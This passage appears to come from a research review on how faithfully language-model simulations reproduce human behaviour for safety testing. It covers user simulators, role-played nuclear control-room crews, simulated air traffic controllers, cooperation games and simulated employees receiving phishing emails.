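The User-Sim researchers concluded that more capable models do not necessarily simulate users more faithfully. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on their index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8. *SimBench*, however, found a correlation of 0.94 between eight models' simulation scores and their results on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

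The two results concern different skills. As with the choices between gambles, a model can accurately predict what people do without behaving that way itself. A simulated customer has to behave as a person would, for example by withholding a detail until someone asks for it or staying confused about an order number for eight turns.

The results also depend on the kind of capability. SimBench's correlation fell to 0.71 when it used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With only eight models, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.94, so SimBench and the User-Sim study may not conflict on this kind of capability.

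Training to be a good assistant probably explains much of the rest. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested only base models, which have not had this training, and found that they became steadily better at predicting people's survey answers and choices in experiments as computing power increased. After assistant training, size seems to help less. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two of six measures of user simulation. When the researchers instead trained models to write the user's side of real conversations, the larger model beat the smaller one on all six. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that some of the most heavily assistant-tuned models are among the weakest at behaving like users, and attributes this to their helpful, agreeable manner.

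Even base models did not improve with scale on every task. Ziems and colleagues expect no improvement from scale alone on at least a third of their behavioural experiments, including some on risk aversion and on learning from related tasks. They then trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on human choices in these experiments. In four of the five experiments where scale helped least, the larger models still had no clear advantage. This is discouraging for research on error, because in these cases people use shortcuts that the models don't.

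Different measures of realism also rank simulators differently. Seven simulators appear in both the User-Sim study and the study by Mehri and colleagues. The two that came closest to real users on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro and HumanLM-opinion, have the lowest User-Sim scores of the seven, and HumanLM-opinion came last of all 31. The tasks may explain this, since τ-bench customers must follow detailed instructions, while Mehri and colleagues gave their simulators only a general goal. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that its small trained simulators agree with human conversations better than frontier models do, yet the 9-billion-parameter version came last of the six simulators that Zhou and colleagues compared. A team therefore can't assume that a simulator that ranks high on a leaderboard will suit approval prompts.

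### Paid participants with nothing to lose

The people in these comparisons also differ somewhat from the users a safety team cares about. The τ-bench participants were playing customers, so they had no purifier to return and nothing to lose from a mistake. They followed instructions that specified what they wanted, whereas a real customer may be unsure or change their mind. Someone with their own money at stake might check the agent's work more carefully, or might be angrier and less clear. The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by using sessions in which people worked on their own projects, but they could replay those sessions only with simulated users.

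The worst outcome in τ-bench is a wrong booking or refund in a fictional database, so these studies provide little evidence about whether simulated people would miss a command that deletes real records. Each study also used only one fixed agent, and all the tasks were in English.

Quality checks make the human baseline more careful than an ordinary workforce. User-Sim used a language model to grade each participant's conversation for effort and role-playing, and kept only the conversations that passed. This is a reasonable way to remove people who didn't take part properly, but it may also have removed some human error.

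*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) shows that results from simulated users may not hold with real ones. Participants edited AI-written summaries for a given audience while the system tried to learn their preferences. With GPT-4o as the participant, two learning methods quickly beat a system that learned nothing. With people, only one of the methods improved between the first summary and the last, and everyone using it seemed to be just cutting sentences. The researchers also saw signs of fatigue and hesitated to call that method better.

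Gröner and Chiou excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, 18 for working too fast to have read the summaries and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which left 30. The exclusions make sense in a study of writing preferences, and the conclusions held under looser exclusion rules. In a study of approval prompts, however, the main finding would be that some people click through without reading.

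## Simulated crews in nuclear accidents and air traffic control

Nuclear engineers estimated how often people make mistakes long before language models existed, and they have tested their estimates against real control-room crews. Those tests set a standard for newer simulations in which a language model plays the crew.

### Estimating how often operators fail

A nuclear plant's risk assessment combines the chance that equipment fails with the chance that people make errors. For the human part, an analyst takes an accident, such as a burst steam generator tube, and lists the tasks the crew has to do. The analyst then defines a failure for each task, such as not isolating the damaged generator in time, and gives it a human error probability.

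In THERP, one of the oldest methods, the analyst breaks a task into steps, gives each step a standard error probability, and then adjusts that probability for performance shaping factors, such as time pressure, workload, experience and the quality of the written procedure. For example, if the standard chance of misreading a gauge were 0.001, time pressure might multiply it by five and a cluttered display by four, giving 0.02.

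Few data support estimates of very small error probabilities. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that most human reliability analysis (HRA) methods rely on experts' estimates, and that it may take up to 1,000 observations to see an error that has a probability of 1 in 1,000. It may take more, since 1,000 independent trials would show no such error about 37% of the time. Experimenters cannot put thousands of crews through a simulator, so they often add faults to a scenario to make errors more common.

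### Testing the estimates on real crews

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supported the largest test of these methods, described in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). Fourteen licensed crews worked through accidents in a full control-room simulator in Halden, Norway, while 13 teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail each task, and why. The crews didn't know the scenarios in advance. Staff analysed the crews' performance without having seen the predictions, and reviewers examined the predictions before seeing how the crews performed.

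Each accident came in an easy and a hard version. In the easy version of the burst tube, all 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator. In the hard version, some of the radiation readings that help identify it also failed, and seven of the 14 crews failed at this task.

The hard version of the other accident shows how much information a count of failures can leave out. The plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, and the crew had to start an emergency cooling procedure before the generators ran dry. The written rule was to start it once the level in two generators fell below 12%. But two of the three gauges had stuck above 12%, so the readings would never meet that condition.

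Seven of ten crews started too late. Two of the three that succeeded did so more or less by accident, because their earlier actions had raised the reactor's pressure enough to trigger a different rule. Only the third had an operator who worked out that the gauges were wrong and persuaded the supervisor to act. Two of the failing crews also suspected the gauges but were absorbed in trying to restore the water supply. In one, the supervisor disagreed with the operators. In the other, the crew started too late even though the supervisor knew about the suspect readings.

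The analysts' predictions for a given task typically differed by a factor of about 100 in the burst-tube accident and about 10 in the other accident, even after excluding the highest and lowest predictions. Many predictions were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. One team gave a 2.5% probability of failure on a task that every crew later failed. As a group, though, the teams mostly ranked the burst-tube tasks in the right order of difficulty, so their predictions were better for comparing tasks than for estimating failure rates.

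A follow-up by the NRC used four crews at an American plant and had at least two teams of analysts apply each of four methods, to separate the effects of method and analyst. These teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers, and their predictions disagreed less. But teams sometimes reached similar probabilities for different reasons. For example, one team might expect the crew to misdiagnose the problem, while another might expect it to diagnose the problem correctly but carry out the remedy badly.

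These tests have limits too. The Halden crews worked without one of their usual members and with screens unlike the controls at their home plant. There were also few of them. If *f* of *n* crews fail a task, the average of the statistical estimate that NRC used for the second accident is

(*f* + ½) / (*n* + 1)

With no failures among 14 crews, this gives an estimated failure rate of about 3%, but the 90% interval runs from 0.01% to 13%. Predictions of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10 would both fit. The assessors therefore put more weight on whether a team had foreseen the difficulties the crews ran into.

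One team, using a method called ATHEANA, predicted most of the failure rates in the burst-tube accident poorly. After seeing how the crews had performed, it adjusted its assumptions and predicted the results of the second accident very closely.

### Three role-played operators

*TEAM-SimHRA* reasonably criticizes these methods for treating the way a crew talks and defers as background. The Halden results suggest that these interactions can matter. Of the three crews that doubted the gauges, only the one whose operator persuaded the supervisor started in time, though that crew also had longer to decide because it had been slow to lower the pressure in the generators.

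The framework replays two nuclear accidents. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but the crew believed the reactor had too much water. They took about 138 minutes to close off the leak, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl in 1986, a crew went ahead with a safety test on an unstable reactor, which exploded.

Three copies of one language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play a supervisor, a coordinator and an operator. Each copy gets a role prompt that sets out what the person knows, what they are responsible for and where they rank. The prompt also describes how they behave under stress, including how readily they challenge a superior, defer to one, or stick to a diagnosis. The simulation then proceeds in rounds, each of which stands for about ten minutes at Three Mile Island or two at Chernobyl:

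1. The program announces the next plant events from a fixed timeline, which the developers took from records of the accident.
2. The supervisor speaks first, then the coordinator, then the operator. Each reads everything said so far before replying.
3. A moderator, also a language model, checks each character against the role prompt, the state of the plant, and the documented behaviour of the real person at that stage. If a character has strayed, the moderator sends it a private note for the next round, which the others never see.

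After the last round, a scoring model reads the conversation and produces five measures. It failed to give a readable result for seven of the 30 Three Mile Island runs and one of the 20 Chernobyl runs. The rest came out as follows:

| Measure | Three Mile Island (23 runs) | Chernobyl (19 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Time until someone names the right diagnosis or remedy | 130–140 minutes | Never |
| Share of dissent suppressed | 100% in every run | 100% in every run |
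| Supervisor's pressure passes down the ranks | 11 runs | 19 runs |
| Commitment to a wrong diagnosis (0–10) | 3–8 | 0–2 |
| Share of procedural decisions that were incorrect | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Runs that passed | 10 | 10 |

A run had to meet four historical criteria to pass, but every valid run met three of them, so only the fourth, the share of incorrect procedures, decided which runs passed. That share had to be between 25% and 50% for Three Mile Island and at most 20% for Chernobyl. A random number between 0 and 100 would pass about 25% of the time for Three Mile Island and 20% for Chernobyl. The actual pass rates were 43.5% and 52.6%, so the scores probably aren't pure noise. The developers present the four criteria together as a demanding standard, but these pass rates are much weaker evidence than agreement on four separate measures would be.

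The developers attribute the failed runs to the scoring model, which they say scored procedures inconsistently while the simulated crews behaved much the same from run to run. They therefore regard the pass rates as lower bounds. They may be right, but the evidence that the crews behaved consistently comes from the same scoring model. A few human experts could read the conversations and determine whether the crews or the scoring caused the failures. The developers suggest expert review for borderline cases.

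### Putting the error in, then measuring it

The moderator is the main reason to doubt the rest of the results, because it steered the simulated operators toward the same history that the developers then compared the output with. In pilot runs, the operators had repeatedly departed from that history in three ways. They recognised the problem or began to fix it too early ("premature escalation"), they abandoned the crew's mistaken diagnosis for a better one ("rational override"), or junior operators challenged their superiors ("authority inversion"). The moderator was meant to correct these departures, and it was active in every reported run.

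Suppose a safety team did this with its simulated employee, who refuses 60% of dangerous commands without any adjustment. The team adds a hidden program that tells her to be less suspicious whenever she is more careful than Anthropic's testers were. Her refusal rate soon settles near 14%, almost exactly matching the human data. The match would show that the hidden program works, but it would give the team no reason to trust her response to a redesigned prompt.

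The moderator often corrected the simulated crew at Three Mile Island, with rates of 22.5% for rational override, 18.1% for premature escalation and 8.9% for authority inversion. *TEAM-SimHRA* describes these figures both as intervention rates and as shares of all interventions, but they can hardly be shares because they add up to only 49.5%. If they are rates per turn and don't overlap, the moderator corrected about half of the crew's turns. The equivalent total for Chernobyl is 23.6%.

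Corrections for rational override at Three Mile Island were concentrated in rounds 9 to 12, which cover roughly minutes 80 to 120. The simulated crews then reached the right diagnosis at 130 to 140 minutes, within about two rounds of those corrections. The developers emphasise that the average delay in passing runs, 134.8 minutes, is only 2.3% below the historical 138. But a moderator that discourages the right diagnosis until the real crew reached it would produce roughly this delay whatever the model's tendencies were. The timeline could also contribute if its later entries report the leak being closed off or the changes that followed.

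The scores are also hard to reconcile with the moderator's record. The delay is supposed to end when anyone in the crew first names the right diagnosis or remedy. Premature escalation means doing that too early, and the moderator was correcting it from about the 30th minute, yet no run has a delay under 130 minutes. The moderator's notes are private, but the remarks that prompted them stay in the conversation, where the scoring model can read them. Perhaps most of those remarks stopped short of a full diagnosis, or the scoring model recognised a famous accident and gave the delay from its training data.

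The results for dissent are similarly puzzling. Junior operators challenged their superiors often enough to need correcting, but the scoring model rated 100% of dissent as suppressed in all 42 valid runs. Both can be true, since the model's definition of suppression includes concerns that others dismiss or ignore. But because the figure never varies, it may reflect the scoring method more than the crews' behavior.

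The set-up encouraged silence in several ways, although the developers call the suppression of dissent emergent because no prompt told an operator to keep quiet. The role prompts described how far each character deferred to authority, the supervisor always spoke first, and the moderator corrected juniors who spoke up too boldly. These features also explain the full chain of pressure in the Chernobyl simulation, from the deputy chief engineer down to the reactor operator.

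In the moderator's record, simulated operators who were not pushed tended to see the problem sooner and speak up more than the real crews apparently did. The same difficulty arises with simulated pupils who already know how to multiply out brackets. A team that used such operators without a moderator would probably underestimate how long a real crew could remain mistaken.

### The developers' defence

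*TEAM-SimHRA* defends the moderator as a stand-in for influences on real operators that don't appear in a transcript, such as institutional norms, role expectations, and the social pressure of a hierarchy. It also describes the moderator as a targeted correction rather than a script, and says future models may need it less as they get better at staying in role.

Real operators work under such pressures, and a language model may well need help to simulate them. But a norm of deferring to the supervisor applies whether the supervisor is right or wrong, while the moderator can check which diagnosis the real crew held and when they gave it up. A fairer substitute for these pressures would be a moderator with no access to the history that checks only whether characters keep to their rank and role. A simulated delay still close to 138 minutes would then be impressive.

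The developers also point out that the simulation distinguishes the two accidents. Commitment to a wrong diagnosis was high in the Three Mile Island runs and almost absent in the Chernobyl runs, while pressure from above appeared in every Chernobyl run but only about half of the Three Mile Island runs. Different prompts and timelines would produce differences like these anyway. The second contrast is also hard to count as a success, because in the developers' own historical baseline, pressure passed all the way down at Three Mile Island too.

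The framework's intended use raises a further problem. The developers hope to feed its measures into risk assessments of accidents that haven't happened, but these accidents have no history for the moderator to enforce. An analyst would have to either remove the moderator, which would change the conditions under which the developers tested the framework, or specify in advance how the crew will fail.

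### Who was in the control room

The developers say that a simulated crew must match the real crew's structure for measures of authority to be valid. The Three Mile Island simulation matches it poorly. It has William Zewe as shift supervisor, Fred Scheimann as control room operator and George Kunder as the lowest-ranking operator.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident gives different roles for two of them. Zewe was the shift supervisor, as in the simulation, but Scheimann was the shift foreman. Kunder, whom the simulation puts at the bottom of the hierarchy, was the superintendent of technical support, a manager who arrived about 45 minutes after the accident began. The simulation leaves out the two control room operators who were at the controls, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust.

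The commission's account of how the leak ended also doesn't fit a simulation limited to three people. Frederick testified that the crew closed the backup valve at the suggestion of a supervisor arriving for the next shift. If so, the leak's 138-minute duration depended partly on when someone with a fresh view arrived. A simulation without that person could still produce the right duration, but it would leave out part of the cause.

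### Hindsight in the historical record

An accident report is a doubtful standard for judging a simulated crew, even if the simulation reproduces it accurately, because people who know how an event ended tend to find it more predictable than it was. Investigators know which instrument reading mattered, so their timeline keeps it and drops most of the others. The crew had to pick it out from all the others while many alarms were sounding.

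Giving a simulated crew the investigators' timeline does part of the diagnosis for it, which could explain some of the rational override. The developers attribute the override to an intrinsic tendency of language models, but they tested only one model and two famous accidents. The characters also had the real operators' names, so the model may have recognised the accident and recalled what was wrong.

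Hindsight also affects which actions count as errors. *TEAM-SimHRA* assumes that the Chernobyl crew understood the flawed test they were carrying out, so it fails any run in which more than 20% of procedural decisions were incorrect. But Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, write that the operators violated safety protocols and misjudged the reactor's stability. Several researchers worked on both. A simulated crew that broke many rules would therefore fail the *TEAM-SimHRA* check even though it would look realistic by the review's account.

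Accident reports also contain little about crews who coped. In 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and that crew closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. Their reactor was running at low power, which gave them more leeway, but the case shows that 138 minutes was one of several possible outcomes. Real crews differ a lot even in identical conditions. In the hard version of the burst-tube accident at Halden, they took between 29 and 59 minutes to reach the same step of the procedure. *TEAM-SimHRA* presents the narrow spread of its delays as a sign of stability, but a realistic simulation of many crews should probably have produced a much wider spread.

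### What would be a fair test

The simplest improvement would be to report runs without the moderator, because the delays in those runs are what the simulation actually predicts. The developers say that fidelity suffered in their pilot runs without it, but they don't give the delays. If simulated crews found the leak after 40 minutes on average, for example, an analyst could at least say how much the method overestimates real crews in this accident.

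Another test would give the moderator a false history in which the crew recovers after 60 minutes, and change nothing else. If the simulated delay moved to about 60 minutes, that would show that the delay depends mostly on the moderator. If it stayed near 138 minutes, the prompts and timeline would explain more of it.

The strongest evidence would come from testing the model on an accident that isn't in its training data. The Halden study shows that researchers can create accidents in a simulator and watch real crews respond, so the historical record isn't the only ground truth, contrary to what the developers argue. Researchers could write a new scenario and record the simulated crews' results before running it with real crews. The scenario has to be new because the Halden results are public and may be in the training data. With ten or more crews, the researchers could compare the spread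 of delays and the reasons for failure as well as the average delay. They could also correct the simulation after one scenario and test it on the next, as the ATHEANA team in effect did.

### Synthetic data about operators

Other researchers use simulation to fill the gaps in human reliability data. HUNTER, an older program with no language model, follows a written procedure step by step alongside a model of the plant, draws a random time for each step, and repeats this many times. The simulated operator fails if the steps take longer than the time available. An analyst can see exactly where each result came from, but has to supply the procedure, the performance shaping factors and the links to the plant.

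Xiao and colleagues object that HUNTER measures error only by time and leaves out its causes. Their alternative, WELLA, predicts an operator's workload. Real operators worked through startups, shutdowns and accidents in 69 sessions on a simulator of a plant with six reactor modules. Afterwards they answered questionnaires about their workload and their awareness of the situation. The main workload score averages six ratings, each out of 100, such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The researchers then had Claude write the reasoning that might lie behind such answers and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the resulting data.

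They report accuracy as *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the three reactor operators, WELLA scored between 0.90 and 0.96, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, almost always scored below zero. WELLA did worse for the operator of the conventional part of the plant (0.42) and for the supervisor (0.38), whose job the prompt described in a single line. The published results for all roles combined match the supervisor's in every digit, presumably because of a copying mistake, so the overall accuracy is unclear.

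This is further evidence that training on human records helps, but the model generates workload questionnaires rather than errors. To turn workload into a probability of failure, an analyst still needs to know how much more often overloaded operators fail, and that is the kind of number that was already missing. Generating more questionnaires wouldn't help, because 69 sessions contain almost no information about errors that happen once in a thousand attempts. The researchers' own comparison with HUNTER also lists WELLA as unable to generalise.

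WELLA's written reasons can be wrong even when its answers look sensible. In one published example, all the reactors are shut down, according to the prompt. WELLA, answering as a reactor operator, rates the plant as moderately unstable and gives the reason that several reactors are starting up, increasing power and connecting to the grid. Adding its ratings for complexity and the number of changing readings gives a total of 11 out of 21. An engineer who saw only the total would have no reason to question it.

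### Controllers who sound right

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) measured this gap between plausibility and correctness in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*. They transcribed the radio exchanges of a small plane on a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay, then gave the pilot's real messages to a language model one at a time and had it reply as the controller. The study covered nine models and five prompts and produced 19,440 replies.

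Another model, GPT-5.5, rated a sample of these replies from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.1 for both proper use of the plane's callsign and brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness, meaning whether the reply gave the right instruction. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 4.24 for callsigns and 2.86 for correctness. These scores overstate the models' performance, because GPT-5.5 rated only the replies that most resembled the real controller's.

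GPT-5.5's ratings may also be too low. A human expert who rated 180 of the same replies scored them about a point higher, with an average of 3.79 for correctness compared with GPT-5.5's 2.89. But both rated correctness lowest and callsigns and brevity highest. The expert could see GPT-5.5's ratings while scoring, so the two sets aren't independent, and the real disagreement may be larger.

Adding a full transcript of another flight to the prompt made replies more similar to the real controller's in eight of the nine models, but made no clear difference to GPT-5.5's overall rating. An example can teach a model how controllers talk, but not where this particular plane should go next. The same change could therefore mislead researchers who check a simulation mainly by whether it looks right, by making a simulated controller more convincing without improving its decisions.

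Adding rules to make the replies more realistic had the opposite effect. A pilot identified mistakes in the early replies, and the researchers turned these into prohibitions and examples in the two longest prompts. Replies produced with the longest prompt were 35% less similar to the real ones than those produced with the shortest. The models often just answered "Roger", even when a pilot needed an instruction. Each "Roger" then became part of the conversation and made the next one more likely. In one case, a model that was repeatedly answering "Roger" failed to hand the plane over to the next airport's controllers.

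To check that the models' own earlier replies were to blame, Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced them with the real controller's messages. With the longest prompt, this removed most of the loss in similarity, and the model that had missed the handover now gave the right instruction and radio frequency. With the shortest prompt, the replacement made no difference. However, the real controller's messages contained wind and pressure readings, and models given these messages began adding made-up readings to their own replies.

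These failures don't imitate human error well. A tired controller might forget a handover, but not because saying "Roger" three times had made a fourth more likely. A controller who can look up the wind speed is also unlikely to invent it. A safety team that counted such failures would be measuring the simulation's weaknesses.

The comparison with a human controller isn't entirely fair, though, because the models had no radar, live traffic or weather data. A person working only from the pilot's messages would also struggle to give the right instruction. In the nuclear simulation, by contrast, the models had an advantage because they worked from a tidy timeline of a famous accident. Simulated operators can therefore seem too competent or not competent enough depending on how much information they have compared with the people they represent.

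The study also fixed the pilot's messages in advance, so each one came as if the controller had said the right thing. A real pilot who got only "Roger" in place of an instruction would have asked again, giving the controller a chance to correct the mistake.

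## Simulated groups and organisations

People who work together catch some of one another's errors and pass others on, so an organisation's failure rate depends on how its members interact as well as on how often each one errs. A simulated group could therefore fail about as often as a real one even if its members don't behave like real people. If this happened reliably, a safety team could worry less about making each simulated employee realistic.

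A simulation can match a group's result while getting individuals wrong because individual behaviour hardly affects that result. A crowd leaving through one narrow gate takes about the same time whatever order people arrive in, because the gate limits how quickly they can leave. A simulation that gets the order wrong should still predict the time correctly for a larger crowd. But a simulation can also match a group because its errors about individuals happen to cancel out, and then its group result may be wrong when conditions change.

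### Players who cooperate about as much as people

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared a simulation with a large human experiment at both levels. In the experiment, people repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in one of two networks. One had 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between two and 16. In each round, a player chose either to cooperate with all neighbours or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 against a cooperator, who got nothing, and two defectors got nothing. Cooperation fell in the early rounds, then settled at a similar level in both networks.

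The researchers ran the same game with nine open-weight models, calling the two choices "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. The models cooperated at very different rates. Llama 4 came closest to the human average in the 625-player network, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Its players reproduced the early fall, the levelling off and the similarity between the networks, but they cooperated less often than people did. The rates were 29.1% for Llama 4 and 36.8% for people in the 625-player network, and 31.4% and 40.5% in the other network.

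Part of this rough match comes from picking the best of nine models, one of which was likely to land near the human average by luck. The match is also much worse for individual results. In the 625-player network, the standard deviation of players' cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among simulated players. The simulated spread was nearly right in the other network, but again far too small in both control versions, where neighbours changed every round.

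The researchers compared the simulated players with a benchmark in which every player cooperates at random with the same probability, set to the human average. In at least two of the four versions, this benchmark matched the spread of human cooperation rates better than the simulated players did.

The simulated players also followed different rules from people. A person's chance of cooperating depended roughly linearly on how many neighbours had just cooperated, and this relationship differed depending on whether the person had just cooperated or defected. In the 625-player network, the simulated players' chance of cooperating twice in a row differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average. After defecting, they responded to their neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with ones who chose at random reduced the 39-point error to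 25 points, so a lack of randomness explained only part of the error.

### Why a matching total doesn't predict the effect of a new rule

A simulation can correctly reproduce how many employees report a suspicious email but still mispredict the effect of a new policy, because different mechanisms can produce the same number of reports. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees report an email. All 30 may have spotted it independently, or ten may have spotted it and each warned two colleagues, who also reported it. If the company then forbids employees to discuss suspicious emails, so that nobody forwards a dangerous link, a similar email will draw 30 reports in the first case and ten in the second.

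Some changes would affect both versions equally. Training that doubles the number of employees who spot the email would produce 60 reports either way, as long as those employees warn different colleagues. But the team can't tell which changes are safe to simulate without knowing something about how real employees behave.

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) also argue that in any model built from interacting individuals, several mechanisms can produce the same group pattern, so reproducing the pattern shows only that a mechanism could be responsible. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that a simulation that matches a group total may help forecast that total under similar conditions. To predict how people will respond to an incentive or an intervention, they think a simulation must also get individual differences and decision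 rules right. A claim that one design is safer than another is a prediction of this kind.

### Prompts that give away the result

A simulated group can also match a known result because the prompt contains it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, reviewed 41 papers that simulate social behaviour with language models, and drew up six requirements whose initials form the name:

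- Profile: agents have different backgrounds, preferences or ways of thinking.
- Interaction: agents influence one another through messages or a shared environment, and don't just read statistics about what others chose.
- Memory: agents keep what they learn and update it over time.
- Minimal control: the prompt contains only what agents need in order to perceive, act and communicate.
- Unawareness: agents don't know the hypothesis or the design of the experiment.
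- Realism: researchers compare the results with data from real people, not only with a simplified theory.

Too little material had been released to assess nine of the papers. The reviewers judged that only four of the other 32 met all six requirements. The moderator in *TEAM-SimHRA*, which steered simulated operators back towards the historical record, would be an extreme breach of minimal control. Even a simulation that meets all six requirements could be wrong about people. For instance, agents can meet the profile requirement by differing from one another, even if they differ less than people do, and none of the 21 simulations in Wu and colleagues' review was claimed to match human variance.

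Zhou and colleagues tested unawareness by giving five models the instructions from the 32 papers and asking what each experiment was about. GPT-4o and Qwen-3 guessed correctly in 53.1% of cases. The bias could arise in those cases but may not, because a model that can name an experiment when asked won't necessarily think of it while playing a participant. The check is still worth copying because it is easy to run and needs no human data. If a model reads the role prompt for a simulated employee and guesses that the study is about dangerous commands, the team should rewrite the prompt.

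The researchers then reran five published simulations with more varied agents, memory, real conversation and fewer hints:

| Simulation | Original set-up | Change in the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | The prompt told agents to show confirmation bias | The line was removed or reversed | Share believing the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents read a list of who liked whom | Agents worked it out from discussion | Stable patterns, such as two friends with a shared enemy, fell from 60.7% to 10.9% |
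| Message passed along a chain | The prompt asked for as much accuracy as possible | The line was removed or reversed | Messages became more distorted |
| Following the majority | Agents read how many others chose each answer | Agents heard the others' views in discussion | Agents conformed less |
| Growth of a social network | Agents read how many friends everyone had | Agents chose friends after talking to them | The pattern moved closer to Twitter's |

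These reruns show that published results can depend heavily on the set-up. Only the social-network rerun had human data to compare with, so the reruns don't show that the new results are closer to human behaviour. Real people do follow majorities, for example, so agents that conform less may be less realistic. The reruns also changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell what caused each difference. For fake news, it is unclear from the paper whether the 32.8% comes from deleting the line about confirmation bias or from telling agents to do the opposite, which would control their behaviour just as much.

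### Simulated security behaviour

Many failures in organisations start with an ordinary security decision, such as whether to trust a web page or open an attachment. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* tests 12 models on 30 findings from 15 human studies. Four of the tests concern attitudes, 11 concern behaviour, and 15 concern relationships, such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk. Each test is scored from 0 to 100, and the models' averages ranged from 50 for GPT-4.1 to 64 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

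The behaviour scores are easy to misread. Each behaviour test compares two conditions. In one of the human studies, people admitted more sensitive things on a casual web page than on a professional-looking one. If *r* is the simulated rate on the casual page divided by the rate on the professional one, then for *r* between 1 and 100

score = 50 + 50 × ln *r* / ln 100

A simulation in which the page makes no difference has *r* = 1 and scores 50. The average behaviour score with simple demographic personas was 56.

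The formula also leaves out the size of the human effect. If the casual page raised people's disclosure from 50% to 70%, a simulation that reproduced this exactly would score only about 54. Some set-ups scored above 95 on behaviour tests, which is possible only if one rate is more than 60 times the other. A very high score may therefore mean the simulation exaggerates the effect, as simulations of survey experiments also tend to do.

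The simulated people were often too careful. One question asked whether they shredded or burned personal documents before throwing them away. When their personas described the kind of behaviour being tested, 754 of 759 gave the highest rating, and only one mentioned lacking the equipment. When their personas described only a general attitude to security, 461 gave the highest rating, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. In a human experiment, people who could control which of their answers would be published revealed more sensitive information, but some simulations showed the opposite effect.

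The researchers recommend such simulations for thinking up possible failures, which an expert can then judge. They advise caution in using the simulations in place of users in safety tests, and say current methods can't reliably estimate how many people will adopt a product or how large an effect will be.

### Employees who know the email may be a trap

A prompt can add still more caution. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated email among 149 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose internal messages became public through legal proceedings. GPT-4o-mini played each employee, using a persona and recent emails from the real person's mailbox.

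At first, email traffic died away because the simulated employees stopped initiating conversations. The researchers fixed this by having 10% of employees send their real historical messages. They also used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each email briefly makes another more likely, to suggest when the other employees should check their mail. The simulated network then had a realistic daily rhythm and patterns of contact. But much of the rhythm came from statistics fitted to the real emails, and the statistical model alone reproduced it better than the full simulation. These results don't show whether a simulated employee can recognise a fraudulent message.

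The researchers turned some accounts into attackers that sent phishing emails to colleagues. Each recipient could flag the message, ignore it, click the link or download the attachment. In the prompt, the researchers warned recipients that the sender might be compromised and that opening a phishing link or attachment would leak information. They also told recipients twice to respond while "taking particular care to avoid falling for phishing attempts."

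Recipients missed 22% of phishing emails when one attacker wrote to random colleagues without reading any earlier messages. They missed 48.5% when the attacker wrote to its most frequent contact after reading recent emails, and 75% when two compromised accounts worked together.

Miao and colleagues added the instruction to represent the caution of real users. Many companies train employees to spot phishing, but a course taken months ago is different from a reminder attached to every message. A real employee has to consider that a message might be fraudulent before deciding whether it is, and the prompt removes that first step from the simulation.

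Among employees who open a message, suppose a share *s* become suspicious. If suspicious readers click with probability *a* and the others with probability *b*, the overall click rate is

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

The instruction makes nearly all simulated readers suspicious, so the simulation measures little more than the click rate among suspicious readers. If 22% of suspicious readers and 80% of unsuspicious readers click, and only 30% of real readers become suspicious, then about 63% of real readers click, but the simulation would still give about 22%.

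The real click rate could be lower than the simulated one, because many employees never open the message, whereas every simulated recipient has to read it. Miao and colleagues don't report a run without the instruction or a comparison with people, so the size and direction of the error are unknown.

Comparisons between attacks are also less reliable. The simulated recipients were better at telling phishing from legitimate email when the attacker was a teammate than when it was a manager two levels up. But a teammate's attachment may be dangerous because nobody thinks to question it, and simulated recipients who question everything can't show this. Running the same attacks without the instruction would reveal how much of the result depends on it.

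The simulation can still support a claim that a particular attack is possible. For example, in the two-account attacks, one account sent a harmless-looking message that made the other's phishing email more believable.

### Planning for an emergency at a graduation ceremony

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes officials who used a simulated crowd in their work. The researchers worked for 16 months with five people responsible for emergency planning and crisis communication at a university. Their final simulation put about 13,000 students, relatives and volunteer coordinators in the university's stadium. GPT-4.1 decided where each person wanted to go and what they wrote to their group, while a rule-based program moved them.

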